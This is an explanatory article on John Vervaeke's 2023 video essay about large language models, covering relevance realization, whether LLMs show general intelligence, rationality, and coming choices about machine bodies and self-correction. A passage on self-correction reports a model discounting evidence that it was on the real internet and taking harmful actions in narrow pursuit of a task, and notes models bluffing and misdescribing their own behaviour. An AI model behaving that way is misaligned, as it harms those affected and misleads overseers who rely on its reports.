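# John Vervaeke's 2023 video essay "AI: The Coming Thresholds and the Path We Must Take"

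## The essay and the ideas it rests on

*AI: The Coming Thresholds and the Path We Must Take* is a video essay of nearly two hours by John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto. It is about large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and what they mean for science, philosophy and spiritual life. Vervaeke made it in April 2023, about a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. He argues that these machines are powerful but neither generally intelligent nor rational, that people will face a series of choices about what to make of them, and that the safest course is to raise machines that care about truth.

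Vervaeke came to AI from philosophy. His curriculum vitae lists a 1997 doctorate in philosophy from the University of Toronto, a degree in cognitive science, and a post as associate professor in the university's teaching stream. He directs its cognitive science programme and a laboratory that studies consciousness and wisdom, according to tim.blog (2023), the website of the podcaster Tim Ferriss. Outside the university he is best known for *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, a series of fifty YouTube lectures. LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, hosted a club on the series. The club's organiser recommended the lectures partly for their relevance to the alignment problem, which is how to get powerful AI to act in keeping with human interests and values. Vervaeke had also given a lecture in October 2018 on why building AI requires people to become wiser.

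In a question-and-answer session for his supporters on 16 April 2023, Vervaeke said he had spent three weeks preparing a response to GPT-4, including six or seven hours walking around Toronto trying out ideas with the entrepreneur and writer Jordan Hall. He hoped to record it the next day. The video was on YouTube by 23 April, when the blog New Savanna (2023) posted it with its description. A podcast version of 1 hour 49 minutes followed on 9 May. Ryan Barton and Eric Foster, the executive director and the media director of the Vervaeke Foundation, which supports his work, take part in the recording.

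Vervaeke's argument has scientific, philosophical and spiritual parts, all of which he summarised in early 2024 on Ken Lowry's video channel, Climbing Mount Sophia. In the scientific part, he argues that engineers have built powerful machines without learning what intelligence is, the outcome he had most feared. In the philosophical part, he argues that intelligence does not guarantee rationality, and that a machine that does not care whether it is right will keep making things up. In the spiritual part, he expects people to look for what is distinctively human in their bodies and in their relation to whatever they take to be ultimate, which would make theology important again. He then turns to the choices ahead, which he calls thresholds, and proposes raising machines to care about truth instead of programming human values into them. The video's description calls the present a *kairos*,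 Greek for a decisive moment, and "potentially the greatest that the world has ever seen".

Several later conversations expand on the argument or contest it. Barton gave a Christian response in an episode that the podcast Voices with Vervaeke (2023) also released on 9 May. Shawn Coyne, an editor and publisher, developed the essay into a series of books. Vervaeke and Coyne announced the series in *NEW AI Book* (2023) and discussed it again with the physicist Brian Keating in Into the Impossible's *Mentoring the Machines* (2024). Lowry hosted Vervaeke alongside Jonathan Pageau, a Christian icon carver and commentator, and the Catholic philosopher D. C. Schindler. Pageau (2024) also posted their discussion as *The Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*.

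### Language models, weak AI and strong AI

An LLM is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers used to calculate how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. Developers start with random numbers, run enormous amounts of text through the network, and repeatedly adjust the numbers to raise the probability of the word that came next. People then compare or grade the model's answers, and the developers use those judgements to adjust the numbers again so that the model produces answers more like the ones people prefer.

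Vervaeke wants to know whether a machine made this way teaches anybody what intelligence is. To frame the question he borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Searle. Weak AI, as Vervaeke uses the term, is any machine that does a job people used to do. In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who did sums; later the cash machine replaced the bank teller. Nobody thinks the cash machine explains the teller's mind. Strong AI is the much bolder project of building a machine that really has a mind, as opposed to simulating one. (Searle's own "weak AI" was slightly different: he meant the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.)

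Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, falls between the two. A cash machine handles one kind of task, whereas a person can solve many kinds of problem in many settings. The closer a machine comes to that range, the harder it is to deny that it has the same kind of intelligence as a person. Vervaeke says people still debate whether strong AI requires generality and whether generality would be enough for it.

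Vervaeke takes his demanding standard for strong AI from a seventeenth-century dispute. Thomas Hobbes proposed that thinking is computation. René Descartes replied that matter, as the new physics described it, is inert and has no purpose or meaning, while thinking is purposeful and anyone who seeks the truth must first understand meanings. Vervaeke says that strong AI must explain how Hobbes could be right, in enough detail to answer Descartes. Because the standard requires an explanation, no test score could meet it. An engineer who only wants a useful machine can ignore it, and Vervaeke does not look down on such work.

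### Relevance realization

Vervaeke's own explanation begins with a difficulty from early AI. Programmers who wrote a robot's knowledge as logical statements had to specify what each action left unchanged as well as what it changed. For example, they had to state that painting a block does not move it or turn off the lights. Researchers named this the frame problem. In the Vervaeke Foundation's *The Crossroads of Predictive Processing and Relevance Realization*, a symposium talk in Leiden, Vervaeke follows the computer scientist Murray Shanahan in separating a technical puzzle from a philosophical one. Logicians have largely solved the technical puzzle of how to represent change. They have not solved the philosophical puzzle of how a mind selects the few things that matter at the moment from everything it could notice, remember or do.

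Chess shows the size of the problem, and chess is about as tidy as problems get. In episode 27 of *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis* Vervaeke starts from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of AI who described problem solving as a search. The solver has a starting state, a goal state, a set of operations that turn one state into another, and some limits it must respect on the way. If F operations are possible at each step and there are D steps, the number of paths is F to the power D. Vervaeke takes an average of 30 legal moves over 60 turns:

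30⁶⁰ ≈ 4.2 × 10⁸⁸

For comparison, physicists estimate that the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Vervaeke says the brain has about 5 × 10¹⁵ connections between its cells. If each connection had checked a trillion paths every second since the Big Bang, they would have covered about 2 × 10⁴⁵ paths, a negligible fraction of the total. According to Petersonsphere's *Combinatorial Explosion*, the example originated with the psychologist Keith Holyoak.

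A good player can't work by considering and dismissing each silly move, because that would already be a search of the whole space. Most of the paths have to be ignored without being inspected. Vervaeke calls the process that manages this relevance realization, and he intends both senses of "realize": becoming aware of something and making it actual. From the inside, it mostly feels like obviousness, as when someone reaches for a cup and doesn't count the tiles. In everyday life it is enough to call this obvious, but somebody trying to build a mind has to explain why it is, because obviousness is not a physical property.

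The arithmetic rules out only exhaustive search. Chess programs work within that limit by pruning and by making rough estimates of which positions look promising, so a machine can search selectively in a game whose legal moves somebody has listed in advance. Vervaeke's harder claim is about life outside games, where nobody has listed the possible actions.

Ignoring information can lead people into error. An algorithm, in the strict sense Vervaeke uses, guarantees an answer or a proof that none exists, and for most problems that guarantee would require searching more or less everything. People therefore rely on heuristics, which only improve the odds, such as controlling the centre of the board or castling the king in chess. A heuristic is also a bias, because it determines beforehand where a person looks. An opponent who notices a player's fixation on the centre can win around the edges,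 as Vervaeke says he has done. Similarly, a person driving a friend to the airport worries about the flight, because plane crashes come easily to mind, and hardly thinks about the car, which is more dangerous. The person has ignored the fact that would correct the mistake. People can't stop ignoring things, because they could not act at all if they did. Vervaeke concludes that whatever makes a creature adaptive also makes it prone to self-deception, and he defines rationality as the learned capacity to notice and correct that self-deception.

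Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012), in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, treat the question of what does this selecting as a problem that runs through all of cognitive science. They look for the answer below the level of ideas and rules. Vervaeke explains why in *Meaning at Risk in the Age of Automated Information Processing*. Thinking of an object as a cup already requires picking out a few of its countless properties. The statement "today will be windy" has endless implications, and a sailor will draw different ones from somebody who plans to stay in and watch films. Being kind to one's child requires different behaviour from being kind to a stranger, and any further rule about how to apply "be kind" would need a rule of its own. Concepts, statements and rules all depend on a prior sense of what is relevant, so they cannot produce it.

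The mechanism in the 2012 paper is closer to budgeting than to reasoning. An organism has limited energy and attention, and it faces trade-offs that it can never settle permanently. One is between finding general patterns and attending to particulars, which resembles fitting a line to points on a graph. A line of best fit touches few of the points but helps predict new cases, while a curve through every point fits the existing data but generalises badly. Vervaeke thinks the brain sets these two tendencies against each other, much as one branch of the nervous system rouses the body and another calms it. Attention to particulars produces variety, compression into general patterns removes most of it, and the cycle repeats as the animal senses and moves. He compares this to natural selection, except that it fits behaviour to the surroundings within a lifetime. The animal's choice between exploring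 for something better and exploiting what it has works the same way. The right balance depends on the environment, so no one could write it down in advance as a rule.

### Prediction, bodies and needs

A creature that picks out what matters now must also anticipate what comes next. To explain this, Vervaeke draws on a theory from neuroscience called predictive processing. *Repeating patterns* (2022) gives a standard description, in which the brain holds a layered model of the world. Higher layers send down predictions of what the senses should report. Any mismatch travels back up, and the brain uses it to correct the model. Perception also involves movement, since an animal tests its predictions by acting on its surroundings.

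Anticipation makes the relevance problem worse, because the further ahead a creature looks, the more possibilities it has to ignore. But the theory also seems to offer a solution in precision weighting, which sets how much each mismatch counts. For example, a creak gets little weight in a busy street but a lot in an empty house. Brett Andersen, Mark Miller and Vervaeke built on this in *Predictive Processing and Relevance Realization* (2022). The host of *Exploring the Mind* summarized their thesis as the claim that trade-offs in precision weighting are central to the ability to ignore things intelligently. In Leiden, Vervaeke compared prediction to genetics and relevance realization to evolution. Genes supply the machinery, and evolution emerges when organisms with that machinery are placed in a demanding environment.

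Vervaeke saw a risk of circularity here. He recalls that his heart sank in 2017 when the philosopher Andy Clark explained precision weighting as a matter of relevance to the task, since a theory that assumes relevance cannot explain it. He thinks his work with Miller overcomes this difficulty, but others doubt that anyone has. Reynolds (2024), in *Framing the predictive mind*, agrees with the spirit of much of this research but thinks supporters of predictive processing overstate how well it handles the frame problem. *What active inference still can't do* (2025), which discusses a version of the theory centred on action, goes further and argues that every framework in cognitive science has so far failed to solve the relevance problem. If that is right, Vervaeke's framework hasn't solved it either, though he has made a good case that the problem is real and offered a promising sketch of an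 answer.

Vervaeke then points out that nothing is relevant in itself, only to someone who needs something. A fire or a tornado organises itself, but it does not seek out the conditions that keep it going. A living thing constantly remakes itself and seeks out whatever will protect and sustain it, which biologists call autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-making. Because it has real needs, some information matters to it and other information does not. He likes to cite the neuroscientist Read Montague's remark that brains care about the information they process and computers don't.

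This is why Vervaeke is attached to what he calls 4E cognitive science, whose adherents see thinking as embodied, embedded in an environment, enacted through what a creature does, and extended beyond the brain. Many researchers share this general outlook. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) presents it as the "enactive" school's answer to the old AI puzzle of how to build something that acts sensibly in open-ended situations. On this view, organisms are sensitive to context because they have to keep themselves alive.

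It follows that a program with no needs of its own cannot fully realize relevance, and Vervaeke applies this conclusion to GPT-4. The weak point is the link between needs and self-making, which I think a sceptic would naturally attack.

People care about chess problems and distant galaxies, and it is not obvious how such concerns grow out of keeping a body alive. *The Problem of Meaning* itself grants that human concerns go far beyond survival and often come from culture. If caring can extend so far beyond its biological origin, perhaps it could have a different origin. A writer at New Savanna, half an hour into the video, complained more bluntly that he tends to see autopoiesis and emergence as "stand-ins for things we don't understand".

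In April 2023 Vervaeke saw the gap as a practical one. A former student of his was working on artificial autopoiesis, and Vervaeke saw no long-term barrier to real machine intelligence. But Jaeger, Riedl, Djedovic and colleagues, including Vervaeke, later argued in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) that an algorithm can imitate relevance realization but never capture all of it. Their abstract attributes the ability to every organism, "from bacteria to humans". The two positions are compatible only if an artificial living thing would be more than a program running on a computer.

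### Meaning and the meaning crisis

Vervaeke thinks people mean this same caring when they call their lives meaningful. He is concerned with meaning *in* life, not the meaning *of* life, a cosmic plan that one might discover, which he considers outside a cognitive scientist's work. He treats meaning *in* life as a metaphor from language, since a life, like a sentence, can hang together and connect to the world. He takes its four components from psychologists: coherence, or experience that makes sense; purpose, an overarching goal; significance, a connection to something real and important; and mattering, the sense that one makes a difference. In Leiden he ranked mattering above purpose and suggested testing for it by asking what you would want to exist even if you did not, and how much difference you make to it now. He thinks all four depend on the fit between a creature and its surroundings,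 which relevance realization keeps adjusting.

That fit is always at risk, because the process behind it works by leaving things out. His example is social media, which can seize attention without having much to do with reality. Societies have traditionally managed the danger with what he calls ecologies of practices, sets of exercises that correct one another's excesses. Communities kept these practices going and explained their purpose through a shared, usually religious, picture of the world. The practices cultivate wisdom, the skill of seeing through illusion and finding what matters in complex, ill-defined situations. His "meaning crisis" is the gradual loss of the practices, the shared picture and the community.

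Vervaeke illustrates this claim with an anecdote about his students. When he asks where they go for information, they hold up their phones. They answer, a little hesitantly, that they go to science for knowledge. When he asks about wisdom, there is usually an anxious silence, though now and then someone suggests a religious institution without much conviction. The anecdote cannot establish such a broad historical claim, but it shows what he thinks has been lost. Many of these students have no religion and don't want to return to one, and they piece together practices on their own, with nobody to tell them when they are going wrong.

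Vervaeke places AI within this history, as a late stage of a culture that already treated information processing as its model of the mind. He says that people need wisdom to navigate the changes AI brings, and that they have lost the means to cultivate it.

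## How to judge whether a machine is intelligent or rational

Vervaeke judges GPT-4 by whether it teaches anyone what intelligence is, whether its abilities are general, whether it works out for itself what matters, and whether it corrects its own errors. He gave his verdicts in the preview of 16 April 2023 and again, more briefly and harshly, in the summary of early 2024. In the preview he granted that GPT-4 does a significant part of what a mind does, but in the summary he called the machines a "pantomime" of intelligence.

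### Does it explain intelligence?

Vervaeke says that knowing how to build GPT-4 doesn't explain intelligence. An explanation should cover every intelligent creature, including chimpanzees, which can't read. GPT-4 was built using an enormous amount of text by people who were already intelligent, so the method can't account for a mind without language. He had hoped that cognitive science would understand intelligence before engineers built a general version of it. In 2024, he said his greatest fear was "that we would hack our way into this". He thought this might be worse than the atomic bomb, since companies, states and armies would get the power while nobody understood more than the engineering.

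A defender of LLMs could reply that the chimpanzee example rests on a confusion between the method of learning and the material. Networks can learn to predict video much as they learn to predict text, and Vervaeke himself thinks prediction is central to animal minds. In the preview he took GPT-4's success as confirmation of some of his main claims, because its developers had mechanised part of what he thinks minds do and got powerful results. That is consistent with his "no", because a machine can be evidence for a theory without supplying one. Steam engines ran for more than a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics, partly by studying the engines.

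Theory has not caught up since 2023. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) makes a complaint similar to Vervaeke's. Scientists usually hope to replace a complicated model with a simpler mechanism, but he thinks LLMs have become more capable as they have become more complicated. He calls this a "Ptolemaic Succession", after Ptolemy, who predicted the planets' positions by adding circles to circles.

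Vervaeke's verdict therefore stands as a judgment of the science, but a machine could fail this test completely and still be intelligent. Parents produce intelligent children without a theory of intelligence, and nobody doubts that the children are intelligent because of that.

### Are its abilities general?

Vervaeke relies on the psychologist Charles Spearman's finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He places the finding in the 1920s, while Krakauer dates it to 1904. Vervaeke says that general intelligence means this tendency to do well across different tests, and that the machines don't have it. GPT-4 could score in the top tenth on what he called the Harvard law exam (presumably the bar exam, for which OpenAI had announced such a result). Yet when he and an academic friend read its summary and evaluation of one of his talks, they found the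 work "canned, generic" and gave it roughly a C by the standards of the last years of high school. By 2024 he was saying that the models could not write a good grade 11 philosophy essay.

The essay example is out of date, as today's models write philosophy well above that level. Vervaeke expected them to improve and said his point was the variation between tasks. The inference from that variation has a problem of its own, which better essays don't fix. Spearman's correlation describes a group of test-takers. It means that whoever beats the others on one test tends to beat them on another, and it allows any individual to be much better at one thing than another. Suppose five imaginary models got these marks out of 100:

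| Model | Law exam | Philosophy essay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 30 |
| C | 70 | 40 |
| D | 80 | 45 |
| E | 90 | 55 |

Across the five models, the correlation between law and essay scores is about 0.99, since each step up in law comes with a step up in essays. Somebody who tested only Model E, which scores 35 points lower on essays than on law, might decide that the two abilities are unrelated. Similar scores on both from a single model wouldn't prove that they are related, either.

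Vervaeke could answer that he was ranking GPT-4 against people, so raw marks don't matter. But this helps him less than one might expect, because people's abilities can be uneven too. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50. If the correlation is 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, a person at the 90th percentile on one test, 1.28 standard deviations above average, would be expected to score 0.64 above average on another, with a spread of √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87 around that. About 23% of such people would fall below average on the second test, giving them a profile a bit like GPT-4's.

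To find out whether Spearman's pattern holds for LLMs, Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-copies, and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. They used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could account for the correlations among many scores. They found that scores on the tests were positively correlated and that there was one general factor, which according to Krakauer accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. In people the figure is usually 40 to 60%. Models with more adjustable numbers scored higher on the factor, with diminishing returns.

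Later studies of other models and tests have mostly found the same. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor in the scores of 156 models across 10 benchmarks. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models and found a strong general factor that grew with model size, alongside smaller factors specific to each test. By the standard Vervaeke chose, then, LLMs show general intelligence, and the pattern is if anything stronger than in people.

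Some of that strength is an artefact of rapid progress. If a sample includes models from both 2019 and 2025, the newer ones will score higher on nearly everything, which raises all the correlations. The research organisation Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures, in which the median rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.73. Krakauer tried to correct for this. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the main component (the general factor) explained 90% of the variation before he removed the trend over time and 77% afterwards.

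It is harder to say what the factor is. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want them all. The benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker component. Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it because they were good at working through computer tasks but comparatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and that work didn't make the models exceptional at mathematics.

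Hardy and colleagues found another sign of separate abilities. Several tuning practices that made models better at following precise instructions were associated with lower scores on a looser reasoning test, after accounting for general ability. Krakauer's results also point towards specialisation. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the main component explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks. After September 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering, it explained 64%. But he had only four models from the later period, so I wouldn't put much weight on the drop. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a project for measuring AI abilities, attributes disagreements in this literature to changing populations of models and to test collections that cover too few kinds of task.

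Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than artificial general intelligence, and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise acquired from training. A student who has memorised the textbooks for every subject would also do well in all of them. Vervaeke can fairly raise this objection, but it differs from the one he made in 2023, on which he seems to have shifted. According to the description of his lecture *What AI Can Never Be* (2025), LLMs have "forms of generalized intelligence" but fall short in embodiment, caring and ways of knowing that involve taking part in the world.

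He was right that the machines are uneven, and they still are. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026) drew the same contrast for general readers in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Human success rates on the same tasks would make the contrast more informative, because writing that code may be harder for people too.

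*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many environments, and denies that this has to be one unified capacity. A machine could therefore count as generally intelligent even if it were superhuman at some tasks and made mistakes on others that few people would make. Some philosophers already think that current models qualify. Their argument, which Daily Nous reported in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than LLMs have provided, and without looking inside anyone's head.

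### Whose sense of relevance is it?

Vervaeke wants to examine how a machine works internally. When a supporter asked him in April 2023 whether GPT-4 performs relevance realization, the process of picking out what matters, he answered that it does to some degree but to a significant degree doesn't.

The "yes" comes from how deep learning works. A network has too few adjustable numbers to store all its training text, so it has to find patterns that hold across many passages while still handling the details of particular ones. This is the cycle of variation and compression from Vervaeke's 2012 paper, so he credits GPT-4 with doing part of relevance realization on an enormous scale. GPT-4 also predicts, as he thinks a mind must, but it predicts only text.

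The "no" is that people had already done much of the selecting. He names three ways in which the machine borrows their judgement:

- **Word statistics.** "Umbrella" often appears near "rain" because people who write about rain care about staying dry. A network can learn the association without any interest in staying dry.
- **The curated internet.** People decide what is worth writing down and how to organise it. An encyclopaedia entry on a town gives its population and leaves out the colour of every front door.
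- **Human feedback.** The people who grade the model's answers steer it towards the parts of its output that they find useful.

Vervaeke says that to the extent that GPT-4 relies on these, it imitates relevance realization without explaining it. His deeper objection, which underlies all three, is that GPT-4 has no needs, so nothing can be relevant to it.

The balance among the three sources has changed since then. Epoch AI reports that developers are investing heavily in reinforcement learning environments, where a model attempts a task and gets a score for the result. For example, a model can earn a reward for writing a program that passes its tests, whether or not a human grader likes the code. The model can therefore learn by trial which steps matter. People still choose the tasks and define success, so the model still borrows from human judgment, but less directly in each decision.

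An experiment by Haznitrama and colleagues fits the idea of borrowed relevance surprisingly well. They adapted a clinical memory test in which a player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries not to search the same box needlessly. The models got the full history of their moves, so they had nothing to memorise. In one comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as images, and 0.989 when the researchers added a text description. The text contained no new information about the state of the game, but it put what mattered into words. The eleven human participants averaged 0.900 from memory and 0.981 with the history in front of them, so their difficulty was mainly in remembering, whereas the models had trouble using the information they were given.

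Weak vision could produce the same result without any deep fact about relevance. The limit also isn't fixed, since Gemini 3 Pro scored a perfect 1.00 on the easy version with images alone, though it dropped to 0.79 on the hard one. The experiment supports the modest claim that someone else can do a large part of a model's task by choosing the words.

People borrow relevance too. A child learns what to notice from parents who point at things, and a medical student learns which shadows on a scan matter from someone who already knows. If borrowing ruled out intelligence, few people would be intelligent. Vervaeke would probably answer that the child starts with hunger, fear and curiosity, and the lessons build on those. His argument would then depend entirely on needs. The three sources show that GPT-4 is a poor explanation of where relevance comes from, as he concluded, but they don't show that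 a machine with borrowed relevance cannot think.

### Does it correct itself?

Vervaeke thinks a machine could be highly intelligent and still irrational, and he says GPT-4 is both. He describes rationality as intelligence turned on itself, a learned ability to correct one's self-deception. Rationality therefore requires intelligence, but intelligence isn't enough, because a clever person can use it to defend a mistake. Self-correction also takes some ability to reflect on one's own thinking and, in his view, a concern for the truth that makes the effort worthwhile.

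He supports this with research on people by the psychologist Keith Stanovich. Vervaeke says that intelligence accounts for about 30% of the variation in rationality, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55, since shared variation is the square of the correlation. That looks low for the broadest measure available. Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak later assembled a long battery of rationality tests, and scores on it had a correlation with cognitive ability nearer 0.7, or about half the variation. Narrower tests of particular biases often give much lower figures. Even with a correlation of 0.7, many intelligent people reason badly, which is enough to support Vervaeke's claim that intelligence is "not sufficient" for rationality. But some of the unexplained variation is measurement error, and a correlation among people can't show how rational a particular machine is, just as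 Spearman's couldn't show how general one is.

The direct evidence is the machines' behavior. Vervaeke says that they confabulate, lie and hallucinate, and that they don't care that they do. The fabrication has continued since GPT-4. In an account of scientists' early work with GPT-5, OpenAI warned that the model could invent plausible citations, mechanisms and proofs, and could pursue an unproductive line of reasoning if nobody corrected it.

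It is less clear whether this comes from not caring. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2023, the base model was well calibrated, meaning that its confidence in its multiple-choice answers closely matched how often it was right. So the network had usable information about its own uncertainty, but later training, including human feedback, made its calibration worse. Adam Kalai and other researchers, most of them at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that models bluff for the same reason students do, because most tests give no marks for "I don't know" and a guess can only help. If so, developers could reduce hallucination by changing the marking. Vervaeke might reasonably reply that a student who stops bluffing only when the marking changes never cared about the truth, though the student would still become more reliable.

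Haznitrama and colleagues tested a simple kind of self-correction with a card-sorting task from clinical psychology. The player sorts cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and learns only whether each choice was right. After several correct answers, the rule changes without warning. More models reached the human range on this task than on the study's other tests, so the stronger ones can abandon a rule when feedback contradicts it. Weaker models working from images mostly went wrong after finding the right rule, either drifting away from it or returning to one that the feedback had already eliminated. Extended reasoning did not always help. Models did better without it on a multiple-choice test of abstract patterns.

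The card task has a correct answer to check against, though, and people who deceive themselves in ordinary life usually don't have one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found something closer to what Vervaeke has in mind when it investigated several cybersecurity incidents in 2026. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was operating on the real internet. Anthropic called this "biased reasoning" and also found that Claude was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. A person who explained away inconvenient evidence to finish a job would clearly be deceiving themselves.

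Asking a model about itself is a poor way to check for such problems. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own traits, including deference and boldness, with their behaviour and found that the two did not match.

If Vervaeke is right, we would expect this gap between what a model says about itself and what it does, because the model would have learned to produce plausible sentences about itself without caring whether they were true. But people also misjudge their own characters, and nobody infers from this that they don't care about the truth. The gap could also arise because a model's answers to questions and its choice of actions depend on partly separate processes.

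## The choices Vervaeke says we will face

In the spring of 2023, people shared steeply rising graphs of AI progress and predicted either utopia or human extinction within a year. Vervaeke found both forecasts ridiculous. Each graph tracked one variable, though AI development depends on many, and people have poor intuitions about exponential growth. Something that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years. If it doubles every nine months, it grows only a hundredfold, and a few noisy early data points may not be enough to show which rate is correct.

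Vervaeke says he described thresholds in the essay, meaning points at which people have to choose what to build, and made no predictions. He told Keating in 2024 that these won't happen "the way the earth orbits the sun", because somebody has to start a project, find the materials and pay for it.

### Will progress run out by itself?

He expects the growth to stop somewhere. On Lowry's channel he said that the machines can't accelerate towards infinite intelligence, because returns diminish and complex systems eventually collapse, as civilisations do. He admitted that nobody knows where the limit is, but took comfort in there being one.

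Some of the best recent evidence on this concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure it by loss, or log-perplexity, which is how poorly the model predicts each piece of a text it hasn't seen, on average. In November 2026 OpenAI published the figure for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, perplexity fell by 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

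This is compatible with diminishing returns. Under the usual scaling laws, each drop in loss takes more computing power than the previous drop of the same size. But loss can still fall faster from year to year if developers add computing power quickly enough or find better methods.

The steep stretch may also be temporary. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of saved-up research and used computing power it already had. If so, the line should flatten once the backlog is gone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also discusses weaknesses in the measurement. The test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. METR itself has noted that two broader indexes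 of ability show no such break, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

So the data neither confirm nor refute Vervaeke's limit, and they don't suggest that it is close. Even if the limit exists, it would offer little reassurance if it were far above human ability.

His distrust of single curves has held up much better. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that pretraining loss doesn't measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares popular extrapolations with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. One extrapolation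 implied that the best models of September 2026 could, 80% of the time, complete tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own research work, about 12 minutes. Benchmark designers prefer tasks with clear-cut results, which most work doesn't have.

### Self-correction

The first choice is whether to leave the machines as they are or make them able to correct themselves. In Vervaeke's early 2024 summary, the main argument for leaving them alone is the resources they require. He compared the energy an LLM needs to the energy needed to run Toronto for two weeks, and adding reflection or a body would take more. People could reasonably decide not to spend more on them.

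They would then have to live with increasingly powerful machines that don't care about their mistakes, or about anything else. Vervaeke worries that such a machine could kill people without intending to, simply because it was indifferent to them. He expects money to force the issue before that. As the machines become more powerful their errors will become more expensive, and companies that lose millions to erratic behaviour will want machines that can catch it. (This is a prediction, whatever he calls it.)

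Vervaeke thinks a company that chooses self-correction may not realise that it would have to build a machine with needs. To correct itself, the machine would have to care whether it was right, and he thinks only something with needs can care.

### Bodies and needs

That leads to the second choice, whether to build machines that maintain themselves. "I don't think there's artificial intelligence without artificial life," Vervaeke said in 2024. His example is the paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims towards food and away from poison. A thermostat also responds to its surroundings, but nothing is at stake for it.

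When Keating asked whether a machine could have what Einstein called his "happiest thought", Vervaeke answered with an idea from evolutionary biology called exaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one purpose takes on another. Tongues, for example, didn't evolve for speech, but people talk with them. Vervaeke thinks that creatures that cared about food and danger similarly came to care about what is true, good and beautiful. This explains how such concerns could have grown out of bodily needs in people, but not why they could grow out of nothing else, since speech, for example, can also come from loudspeakers, which have no tongues.

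Vervaeke acknowledges that giving the machines robotic bodies would require mining, rare metals and transport on a huge scale, and he thinks it would make the alignment problem worse by orders of magnitude. He would still consider it, because he doubts that programmed rules can constrain a machine that keeps reorganising itself and thinks a machine that cared about standards could hold itself to them.

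According to the notes at New Savanna, Vervaeke and his colleagues worried in the essay that the military and the pornography industry would be the main drivers of embodied AI. The worry is plausible, since both have money and an obvious use for bodies. But neither has much use for a machine with needs of its own. An army wants a drone that will fly into its target, so self-preservation would be a defect. These industries could make robots common without anyone crossing the threshold that Vervaeke cares about. Those robots would have the dangers that come with bodies and still be as indifferent as present machines.

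### A society of machines

The third choice is whether to build many machines that correct one another. Vervaeke gets there partly from statistics. Any system that learns from limited data can err by being too rigid, which statisticians call bias, or by reacting too much to the particular data it happened to see, which they call variance. When a system estimates a fixed quantity,

average squared error = bias² + variance

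Suppose a walk takes 20 minutes on average. Machine A always predicts 15. Its bias is 5 and its variance is zero, so its average squared error is 25. Machine B repeats the time of the last walk, which is 12 or 28 minutes equally often. It has no bias, but its predictions are always 8 minutes from the average, so its average squared error is 64. Making B more rigid would reduce its variance but could add bias.

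A group can partly escape this trade-off. Four copies of A would still answer 15, but if four machines like B make independent errors, the average of their answers has a variance of 64 ÷ 4 = 16, which beats both A and B. If the B machines' errors instead had a correlation of 0.5, as the errors of models trained on similar text might, four of them would score 40, and adding more machines could never bring the score below 32.

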